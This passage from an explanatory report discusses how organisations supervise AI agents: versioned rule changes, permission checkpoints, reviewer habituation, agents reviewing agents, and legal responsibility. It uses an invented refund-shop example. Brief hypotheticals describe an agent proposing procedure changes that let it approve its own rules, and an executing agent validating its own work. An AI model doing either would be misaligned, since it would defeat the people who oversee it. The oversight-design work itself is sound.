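| Proposal | The old and new wording, and who drafted it | Change "£100 or less" to "£150 or less"; drafted by the agent |
| Reason | The evidence and the cases behind it | Staff checked 300 recommendations to pay and found 8 errors, or 2.7%; the old limit assumed 4% |
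| Reviewer | Who decided, what they decided and what they rejected | The customer service manager accepted a three-month trial and rejected a permanent change |
| Version | A number and a starting date | Version 2, from 1 February 2027 |
| Rollback | What to restore, and when | Version 1, if staff find more than 4 errors in the next 100 recommendations they check |
| Expiry | The date or event that ends the rule | 30 April 2027, or earlier if the shop changes the model |

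By the shop's earlier calculation, an error rate of 2.7% makes review worthwhile only above about £150. But if the true error rate were still 4%, a sample of 300 would contain eight or fewer errors about 15% of the time. The manager accepts only a trial because of this uncertainty, which a reviewer who looked only at the wording would have missed.

For a larger change, such as a new skill for assessing photos, the shop should test the final version on claims that weren't used to write it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets three conditions for accepting an update. The update must improve at least one main objective by a minimum amount, must not worsen any protected ability by more than a set tolerance, and must pass every mandatory check. The shop might require the skill to agree with experienced staff on at least 3 percentage points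 more claims, while wrongly doubting at most 1 percentage point more of the valid ones. The shop has to set those figures before the test, or it will be tempted to choose ones the skill already meets. A high score can't make up for a failed mandatory check, such as a payment above the limit.

The shop should also record what kind of change it is making. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) observes that edits to an agent's tone and edits to what it does are both changes to text. "Be more accommodating to upset customers" looks like advice on tone, but the agent might respond by paying more claims. Xi argues that an organisation therefore needs labelled types of change, a gate outside the model's context and a stable record of what happened. A person should confirm the label, because it would not help if the agent could call any change a matter of tone.

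Different changes can then go to different reviewers. Staff could approve a note about a faulty batch of vases, while the manager approves a new payment limit. Changes to the test claims or the amendment procedure should go to the owner. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that approval of such changes stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. Otherwise an agent could propose a harmless-looking change to the procedure that lets it approve its own rules.

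Approving changes one at a time can still miss a gradual decline. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that rejected any edit that made it fail a task it had previously solved. Five similar edits passed this test, and performance fell by 14% after the sixth, although no single edit had broken the rule. The refund shop could guard against this by running all its rules on the same 200 old claims every month and comparing the results with those from several months earlier, as well as with those from the previous version.

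Rollback removes rules that turn out to be wrong, but rules that were right when written can also become outdated, and those need expiry dates. A warning about October's faulty vases, for example, will eventually lead the agent to treat good ones as suspect. When a higher payment limit expires, the shop can return to the previous, lower limit until someone renews the higher one. The ban on lying to customers should have a review date but no expiry date, so that it can't lapse because someone forgot to renew it.

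## Approving plans and supervising the work

Even with good rules, the refund agent will meet claims the rules don't settle, and it will sometimes misapply rules that are clear, so the shop has to decide when a person reviews its work. That person needs enough information to recognise a mistake and enough time to act on it.

### Four chances to step in

During a task, people can approve the agent's plan, answer its requests for permission to take particular actions, interrupt it, and review what it produces. Each of these requires different knowledge.

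| Checkpoint | What the person decides | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Whether this is the right way to do the job | The goal, the choices the plan leaves open, and any step that nobody can undo |
| Permission for one action | Whether the agent may do this now | What the action will change, and whether the task calls for it |
| Interruption | Whether to stop or redirect the agent | What the agent is doing, and what it should be doing instead |
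| Review of the result | Whether to accept the work | What the agent actually did, and some evidence besides its own account |

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a checkpoint has to come before the consequence, give the person a basis for judgement that is independent of the agent, and have the power to stop the action. A manager who first sees a refund after the money has left can't withhold consent, however well informed they are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the system controls tool use, but only six made clear where its checkpoints were. Some developers may have controls they haven't published.

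The laboratory agent in *HERA* (2026), which measures quantum devices, has unusually explicit checkpoints. In one mode, the agent writes each measurement step and the operator runs it. The agent may run the steps itself only after the operator grants autonomy with an agreed phrase and the equipment passes a list of checks, such as whether the magnet is at zero field. Some operations always need the operator's consent, and others are banned. The operator can interrupt a step or withdraw the grant at any time. Separate software rejects settings outside the device's limits before any hardware moves, so safety doesn't depend on the operator noticing a wrong number.

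The typical permission request in commercial products shows a raw command on a single line, which gives people far less information than a plan or a preview of file changes, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script's author put in it. Uninformative requests like this played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper draws on, and automatic approval played a part in 80. At the refund desk, a request should show the amount, the photo, the order and the rule that sent the claim to a person, because a reviewer can't judge a claim from a button marked "Approve refund?" alone.

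The agent can help a busy supervisor by pointing out what deserves attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent looks for ambiguities in a plan before carrying it out and asks about any that matter. Before it reports back, it reviews its work for failed tools and departures from the plan. Ten tool calls or five minutes of work are enough to trigger a review of the result. The supervisor is still relying on the agent's own account, however.

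### Permission requests that people approve by habit

Until Anthropic changed the default for several plans in August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people stop paying close attention to what they approve when there are so many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

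Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In auto mode, where a model instead of a person checks each action, the model blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

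The testers' own code was not at risk, and someone guarding a live database might check more carefully. Anthropic also published these results to justify a change to its own product. It doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

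Developers describe their own habits more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which would defeat the purpose of using an agent to save time.

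Writing rules in advance should reduce the number of questions an agent asks, but it doesn't necessarily improve the answers people give. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

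The rule-writers did worst, blocking unrequested actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the people who decided on every action and 14.5 points lower than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why these people approved so much. At the refund desk, rules that settle claims reduce the number of questions people have to answer, but sending a claim to a person helps only if that person examines it.

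### More autonomy and more interruptions

People change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones.

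New users probably interrupt less often because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of the change may have other causes, since people who dislike the product stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that people interrupt at the right moments.

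On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its pauses, it offered a choice between approaches. These pauses are valuable because the supervisor doesn't have to be watching, but they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so it won't pause when it is confident but wrong.

Companies that put agents into regular use in 2025 gave them limited freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or on trial. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said no more than 10 and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate the agent's work, 74% relied on people. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in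 advance. The survey sample leaned towards the researchers' own contacts, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating its percentages as lasting estimates.

Software developers also worked in small portions, even when they had long plans. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 between August and October 2025. Two of those observed had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine of the 13, all working on tasks within their expertise, reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't always read the code but watched the agent's decisions closely and tested the program.

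Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and each prompt led to around 10 actions. A model classified the decisions from the transcripts, so the percentages are approximate. The results fit Huang's finding that developers kept control of the design, though a typical prompt now led to more work than most of Huang's developers had allowed at once.

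In its February report, Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the later test with planted commands supports its argument for routine requests. The argument is weaker for irreversible actions, because a refund, for example, can leave the account before anyone interrupts. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared to be irreversible. If that is roughly right, a person could approve all of those without being interrupted constantly.

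### Whether people improve the plans they approve

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This may be partly because people can judge whether a plan is what they want, while judging a command often takes technical knowledge. But a high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections improve the work.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three tasks came with flawed plans and three with correct ones. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

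The table shows how often the agent completed three of the tasks correctly, followed by the average for all six.

| Task | No involvement | Edit the plan | Correct the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

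In the currency task, the plan put two trades in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, though few succeeded. The alarm plan was already correct, and editing it made the results significantly worse. The trip plan was also correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent that error, but people who checked each action could catch it. Across all six tasks, neither editing the plan nor checking each action made a significant difference.

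Involvement didn't help people judge when to trust the agent, either. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan, and counted trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one as a right answer. About half the answers were right in every group. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan. Involvement made the work more demanding without significantly changing people's general trust in the agent, so the study doesn't show that it reassured them.

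GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are a poor guide to how agents perform in 2026. The participants also had no real trip to take or bill to pay, and they had to learn an unusual format for plans. The finding that people trust plausible but flawed plans is more likely to last, since better models write more plausible plans. Plan approval can still be useful. The person who rejected the first FutureShorelines plan knew the program and could see that the plan would overwrite it. Reviewers need that kind of knowledge, and they probably shouldn't feel that they have neglected their job when they leave a good plan alone.

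### Losing the skill that supervision needs

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who handle only the hard cases lose the practice they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the same argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about people who monitor automatic industrial plants. Supervisors get less practice as the automation improves.

There is good evidence that supervising an agent takes expertise. Eleven of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed, and 65 of the 99 they surveyed, described their existing knowledge as critical to using agents well. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a model rated each user's expertise in the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link. Most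 of the gain was between novice and intermediate users, so a competent supervisor may do almost as well as an expert.

Evidence that supervisors lose this expertise is thinner. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. That is closer to never gaining a skill than to losing one. Showing a loss would require following experienced supervisors over a long period. People may also become better at recognising an agent's usual mistakes, though this won't help much with unfamiliar ones.

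The refund shop is most at risk when it hires new staff. Someone who has handled claims for ten years will remember what a suspicious photo looks like, but new staff may never learn if they only approve the agent's recommendations. They should therefore decide claims themselves before they supervise the agent.

### How many changes a person can review

Even a skilled reviewer has limited time. OpenAI's engineers merged an average of 3.5 changes per person per day, and later between five and ten. Lopopolo doesn't say how long a proper review would have taken, so the table uses three assumed times.

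| Time per review | 3.5 changes a day | 5 changes a day | 10 changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| 60 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 hours |

At 3.5 changes a day, reviews of 10, 30 and 60 minutes would take about 7%, 22% and 44% of an eight-hour day. Half-hour reviews would have been manageable at that rate, since they would have taken just under nine hours a week, not much more than the Friday each engineer was already spending cleaning up poor code. At ten changes a day, half-hour reviews would have taken more than half the engineer's time, and hour-long reviews would not have fit in the day.

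People with too much to review may review less thoroughly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.

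Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the study, and if these improved their code, that would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Without a measure of the code's quality, the data can't show whether reviewers became careless or had less to criticise.

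*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and concludes from modelling, not from a study of people, that asking about more actions can make a system less safe. The catch rates from Anthropic's test show how this could happen. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous requests in the first 50 and 5% in the rest, they catch 11% overall. If a filter sent the reviewer only the 20 most suspicious requests, they would still catch 17% of the dangerous requests they saw. The filter would improve safety if it passed on more than about 65% of the dangerous requests, and reduce it if it passed on fewer.

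The same approach works for code. If an engineer has ten changes a day that would each take an hour to review, reviewing one and leaving the rest to automatic checks cuts review time from ten hours to one. The engineer should pick a change that would be hard to reverse, or one that affects the tests and rules the team uses to judge other changes. Reviewing a few randomly chosen changes as well would show whether the selection misses anything important.

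### When agents review agents

OpenAI's engineers made human review optional and moved nearly all review to agents. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can examine, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". An agent could fix most bad changes soon after the merge, while waiting for human review would delay every good one. Lopopolo acknowledges that this approach would be irresponsible in a team that produces fewer changes. It would also work badly for a refund desk, because the shop can rarely recover a payment.

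The obvious objection is that the executor's side is approving its own work. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also supply the explanation and validation used to justify it. Only four of their 63 documents made clear that the validator was independent of the agent. At OpenAI, agents wrote the product, its tests, its evaluation software and the review comments, so an error in one could easily recur in the others.

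A separate reviewing agent is less likely to catch errors that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the agent doing the work. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 changes contain a fault and that the reviewer catches 80% of the faults it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all ten, it misses two. If five come from a shared misunderstanding, it misses those five and one of the others, making six. Researchers have acknowledged this problem in their own work. *The Default Trap* (2026) used one model to prepare plans, play the user and judge whether agents had followed the rules. The paper's statement on AI use acknowledges that giving one model several roles allows related errors, and that checks which don't depend on a model help to examine them.

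The best evidence for automated review is auto mode's 89% catch rate, which shows that a model can be much more attentive than a person clicking through requests. But recognising a dangerous command is easier than judging whether a large code change does what users need, and neither Anthropic nor Lopopolo reports how often reviewing agents approve faulty code. OpenAI's engineers kept some independent control by writing the acceptance criteria, judging outcomes and approving releases. Because people reviewed so little code before it was merged, a great deal depended on those later checks.

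Agent review is more convincing as a way to direct human attention than as a replacement for it. The reviewing agent should start in a fresh session, preferably with a different model, and the executor should not be able to change the reviewer's instructions or tests. People also need to check some of the work the reviewer approves. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, those that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. They sent outputs with low confidence scores to experts and sampled those with high scores.

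The refund shop could measure its reviewers the way Anthropic measured its testers. Each month it could add 20 invented claims with known faults to the queue, and cancel any payment before money moves. If the reviewing agent catches 16 and the staff catch 3, the shop should give the staff fewer claims and better information about each. Otherwise staff approval would stop few bad payments, though staff might still be blamed for them.

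## Deciding in advance who answers for the result

If the refund shop's staff approve a payment they should have stopped, whether they deserve the blame depends on who else could have prevented the mistake. Phrases such as "human oversight" obscure this because the human could be an engineer at the company that trained the model or the clerk who gave the agent the job.

### Five parties to one mistake

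Suppose a customer buys three blue vases from October's faulty batch, and all three crack in the same place. The customer sends three photos. The agent mistakes them for copies of one photo and recommends closing the account for fraud. Someone on the fraud staff approves, and the customer loses the account and £300 in store credit.

| Party | Part in the mistake | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that confuses similar photos | The documentation warned against using it to compare photos |
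| Deployer (the shop) | Put the agent on fraud cases after testing it only on refunds | A person approved every closure |
| Author of the standards | Wrote that repeated photos are a sign of fraud, with no exception for faulty batches | Nobody mentioned the faulty batch |
| Approver | Approved the closure without opening the photos | The screen showed only a summary, and 60 cases arrived that day |
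| Employee who started the task | Told the agent to check every account with more than one claim | The shop provided the tool for this purpose |

All five defences could be true, and most shift the blame to another party. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) describe the same pattern with weapons. Manufacturers usually hold the user responsible, while commanders may point to limitations or malfunctions in the system.

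Whoever set the standards is the easiest of the five to overlook. The World Economic Forum argues that company boards watch for technical faults, but that the more typical failure is an agent very competently pursuing a flawed measure. Investigators who looked only for a malfunction might blame the photo comparison and never examine the rule about repeated photos.

Developers of AI agents use contracts to limit their own responsibility. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, so the user answers for the output however much the agent did on its own. The paper proposes recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried out the change and who deployed it, so that nobody has to work this out after a failure.

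Researchers disagree about how much responsibility the end user should bear. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the service and, once the user has accepted the terms, holds the provider responsible only for serious bugs. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) assigns almost no responsibility to an end user who neither authorised the action nor was warned of the risk. The disagreement is about whether using a system amounts to accepting its risks. That assumption is reasonable for a shop that read the terms and could have bought something else, but much less so for a clerk whose manager told them to use the tool.

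### The responsibility gap

According to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a party is morally responsible for an outcome only if it caused the outcome, is capable of moral choice, and had a relevant duty. In the paper's example, a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but can't yet act on moral principles, so we might hold the parent responsible instead. The paper also separates the duty a person has beforehand from the blame they deserve afterwards for neglecting it.

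*Instrumental Robots* notes that most philosophers who write about the problem put current AI in the child's position. The agent caused the account to be closed, but it isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that the people around a learning machine may not deserve blame either. Traditionally, the manufacturer or the operator answers for what a machine does. But if a machine learns its behaviour, neither can predict it even in principle, and Matthias held that nobody can fairly answer for behaviour they could not predict. Society therefore has to either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

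In the vase case, nobody at the developer instructed the agent to confuse cracked vases, and no manual could have listed that error. The argument is strongest for specific mistakes like this one and weaker for general kinds of mistake, since anyone who tested the agent on similar photos could have learned that it sometimes confuses cracked vases.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would deserve the blame, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined how someone is blamed anyway. Elish studied high-profile accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447, and the press coverage of them. People often attributed responsibility to a human operator who had limited control over the automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC,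 an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest operator.

The nearest operator can be at fault and still carry more than a fair share of the blame. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* notes that people also asked about the engineers and the company's leaders.

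Professional norms can create crumple zones too. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* places the responsible use of clinical AI "squarely with the human actor", meaning the nurse. That is fair if the nurse ignores an obvious warning, but unfair if the hospital bought a poorly tested system and gave the nurse no way to check its advice. *Diffused responsibility* raises a harder case, in which a clinician disagrees with the system but follows it because it has always been right before. The clinician had the authority to refuse but, given the system's record, also had a good reason not to.

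### What counts as control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for control that can support responsibility. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

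Tracking failed in the vase case because the agent didn't take into account a faulty batch, which the shop would have regarded as a good reason to pay. Tracing also failed, because the developer's engineers knew the model confused photos but not that the shop used it to detect fraud. The fraud staff knew how the shop used it but didn't know about the weakness.

By this standard, a person who approves every closure may have no meaningful control. But the agent could pay refunds on confirmed returns without asking anyone and still be under control, provided that its rules reflect the shop's reasons and someone understands how it can fail. This is encouraging for an organisation that separates rule-making from execution, because careful standards can provide much of the control that repeated approvals don't.

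### The reply that people assigned the duties badly

Many writers deny that the technology itself creates a gap in responsibility. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* holds that responsibility stays with the people who design a system and delegate to it. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, summarises a Stanford white paper which argues that autonomy alone should not create a gap in civil liability.

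This approach has some historical support. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* (a kind of corporate body) to modern corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years these have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. An AI agent can act without such an officeholder. If that is the problem, a firm can solve much of it by creating such offices and appointing people to them.

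The reply applies to most of the vase case. The shop could have tested the agent on similar photos, passed the supplier's warning to the person who wrote the rules, and given the approver time to look. Not predicting the exact mistake is a poor excuse, because the shop chose not to look for mistakes of that kind.

But even when everyone does their job, a well-tested agent will make rare mistakes, and eventually an innocent customer will lose an account. Kiener (2024) argues that people can owe an answer without being at fault, and uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The shop would similarly owe its customer an explanation and the lost £300. It therefore needs someone whose job is to put mistakes right, whether or not anyone is to blame.

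*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when agents produce more than people can understand, reviewers still have the formal power to approve the work but don't know enough to judge it. Extra automated checks can make this worse by encouraging reviewers to rely on them. The paper recommends making people responsible for batches of decisions or for the whole system. No one at the refund desk could fully explain each of several hundred small payments, but the customer service manager could answer for the daily limit and the monthly error rate.

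A small firm like the refund shop can decide what its own manager must do, but it has little power to make a model developer accept more responsibility than the standard terms provide. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Workers who answer for decisions they did not make

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) provides evidence of how this feels to employees. The researchers interviewed 16 US-based workers, six in healthcare and five each in finance and management, who had all regularly used an AI system at work for at least three months. They distinguished authority, which belongs to whoever issues the decision, from accountability, which falls on whoever must justify it or bear its consequences.

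In healthcare, clinicians had both. A radiologist said that people still "make the final call", and wanted the system to warn when poor scan quality might affect its performance. In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff explained the results to customers. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations who got opposite decisions. The officer could only tell them "I'm sorry". Two branch managers had seen customers who went bankrupt after medical costs or natural disasters. The system gave them few ways to record such circumstances or change the outcome.

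The management cases are the most relevant to plan approval. A recruiting director could formally reject the system's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A power to reject means less if only rejections require an explanation. The refund shop could reduce this pressure by asking its fraud staff to explain their decision in one sentence, whichever way they decide.

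The study is small and didn't aim to be representative. Each role came from a different industry, so the interviews can't separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of working in a bank. Bank staff had to explain head office's refusals long before AI. Their complaint that they couldn't find out why may be more specific to AI, and a firm can address it by giving staff reasons they can pass on and a way to correct the case.

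SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports on a multi-year field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where workers also had to defend decisions made by AI. This duty often pushed workers to go along with the AI if they had no way to go on learning from those who heard their explanations. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, staff expected to remain responsible for activities they had handed over to an agent.

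### One name or a whole system

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed and 10% were neutral, according to SmarterArticles. Simon Chesterman, who agreed, pointed out that autonomy in engineering differs from autonomy in morals or law. Tshilidzi Marwala strongly disagreed and said such governance does not necessarily fail. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a firm can plan for an agent that acts alone without believing that the agent can be blamed.

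Executives may be less clear about the distinction. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) reports that 69% of those surveyed agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable" requires new approaches. That wording implies that a company can hold an agent accountable, an idea most of the expert panel would probably reject.

The article on the panel recommends naming a person accountable for every decision, but also governing the whole system, including its developers, the company that deploys it and the people who set its scope. These recommendations are hard to combine. SmarterArticles observes that naming someone is much easier than setting up a system of shared responsibility, so the nearest employee may end up with all of the responsibility. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* also recommends a named owner for each agent's behaviour. This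 tells people whom to call, but no single owner at the shop is likely to control the testing, the rules, the staffing and the contract with the developer, so it makes more sense to name a person for each duty.

Someone also has to answer for how the steps fit together. SmarterArticles describes a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* on a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's workflow. Errors can build up in a similar way. If a case passes through five steps and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process is right about 95% of the time. Everyone responsible for a step could report meeting a 99% target while about one case in 20 goes wrong, so the shop needs a target for the final result and a person who answers for it.

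### The law in December 2026

The law mostly determines which organisation owes something to an outsider, and it leaves a firm considerable freedom to divide the work among its own staff.

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's site said it did not give the discount after travel. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded about C$650 in damages. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action by an agent. Still, a shop whose agent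 misstates a refund deadline should not expect the same argument to succeed.

California has barred a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else shares the fault. The law does not set out how the developer and the shop should divide the cost. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists factors from existing injury law that could help courts decide this: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and departure from the assigned task.

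Legislators could also shift liability to whoever has control. The European think tank interface describes vehicle laws that hold the manufacturer or software developer responsible for how a self-driving car drives, and protect a user who has no effective control. A proposal from Harvard, discussed in a Harvard Gazette interview (2026), compares agents to canines on a scale from Pomeranians to wolves, since both can cause harm without being human. According to SmarterArticles, the aim is to place liability on whoever actually controls the agent.

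The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the division of work inside a firm. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to build in human oversight measures so that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't explicitly mention time, but these people would need time for the support to be of much use.

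A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but tools for recruitment or for assessing people's creditworthiness generally do. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25, for example by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This could happen to a firm that turns a general-purpose agent into a tool for ranking job applicants.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. According to AIhub, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed enforcement. The package sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

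Europe's rules on compensation also leave gaps. The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must implement by 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover the customer's lost store credit. Giessler (2026) notes that it also does not cover harm that arises without a defect, and that the EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the remaining gaps in liability for agents are most serious for model developers. Until the law fills these gaps, a deployer has to rely on its contracts. INSEAD Knowledge advises companies to state clearly in their contracts with suppliers and clients who is responsible for what.

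Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance that includes a section on making people meaningfully accountable. According to Software Architecture Gathering's *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), the framework defines meaningful human control as understanding, the capacity to intervene, and traceability combined. This definition is more practical than the 2018 philosophical account because a firm can check whether a reviewer has a stop button and a record to consult. But it gives less guidance on whether the system responds to the right reasons, which was half of the problem with the vases.

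### An assignment for the refund desk

The shop can put these ideas into a table. Each row lists one duty, the name of the person responsible for it, and the authority, information and time that person has to do it. The names and figures are invented.

| Duty | Who answers | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the refund policy and the agent's permitted uses | Helen Marsh, owner | Can change the policy or withdraw the agent | Monthly errors, complaints and costs | Half a day a month |
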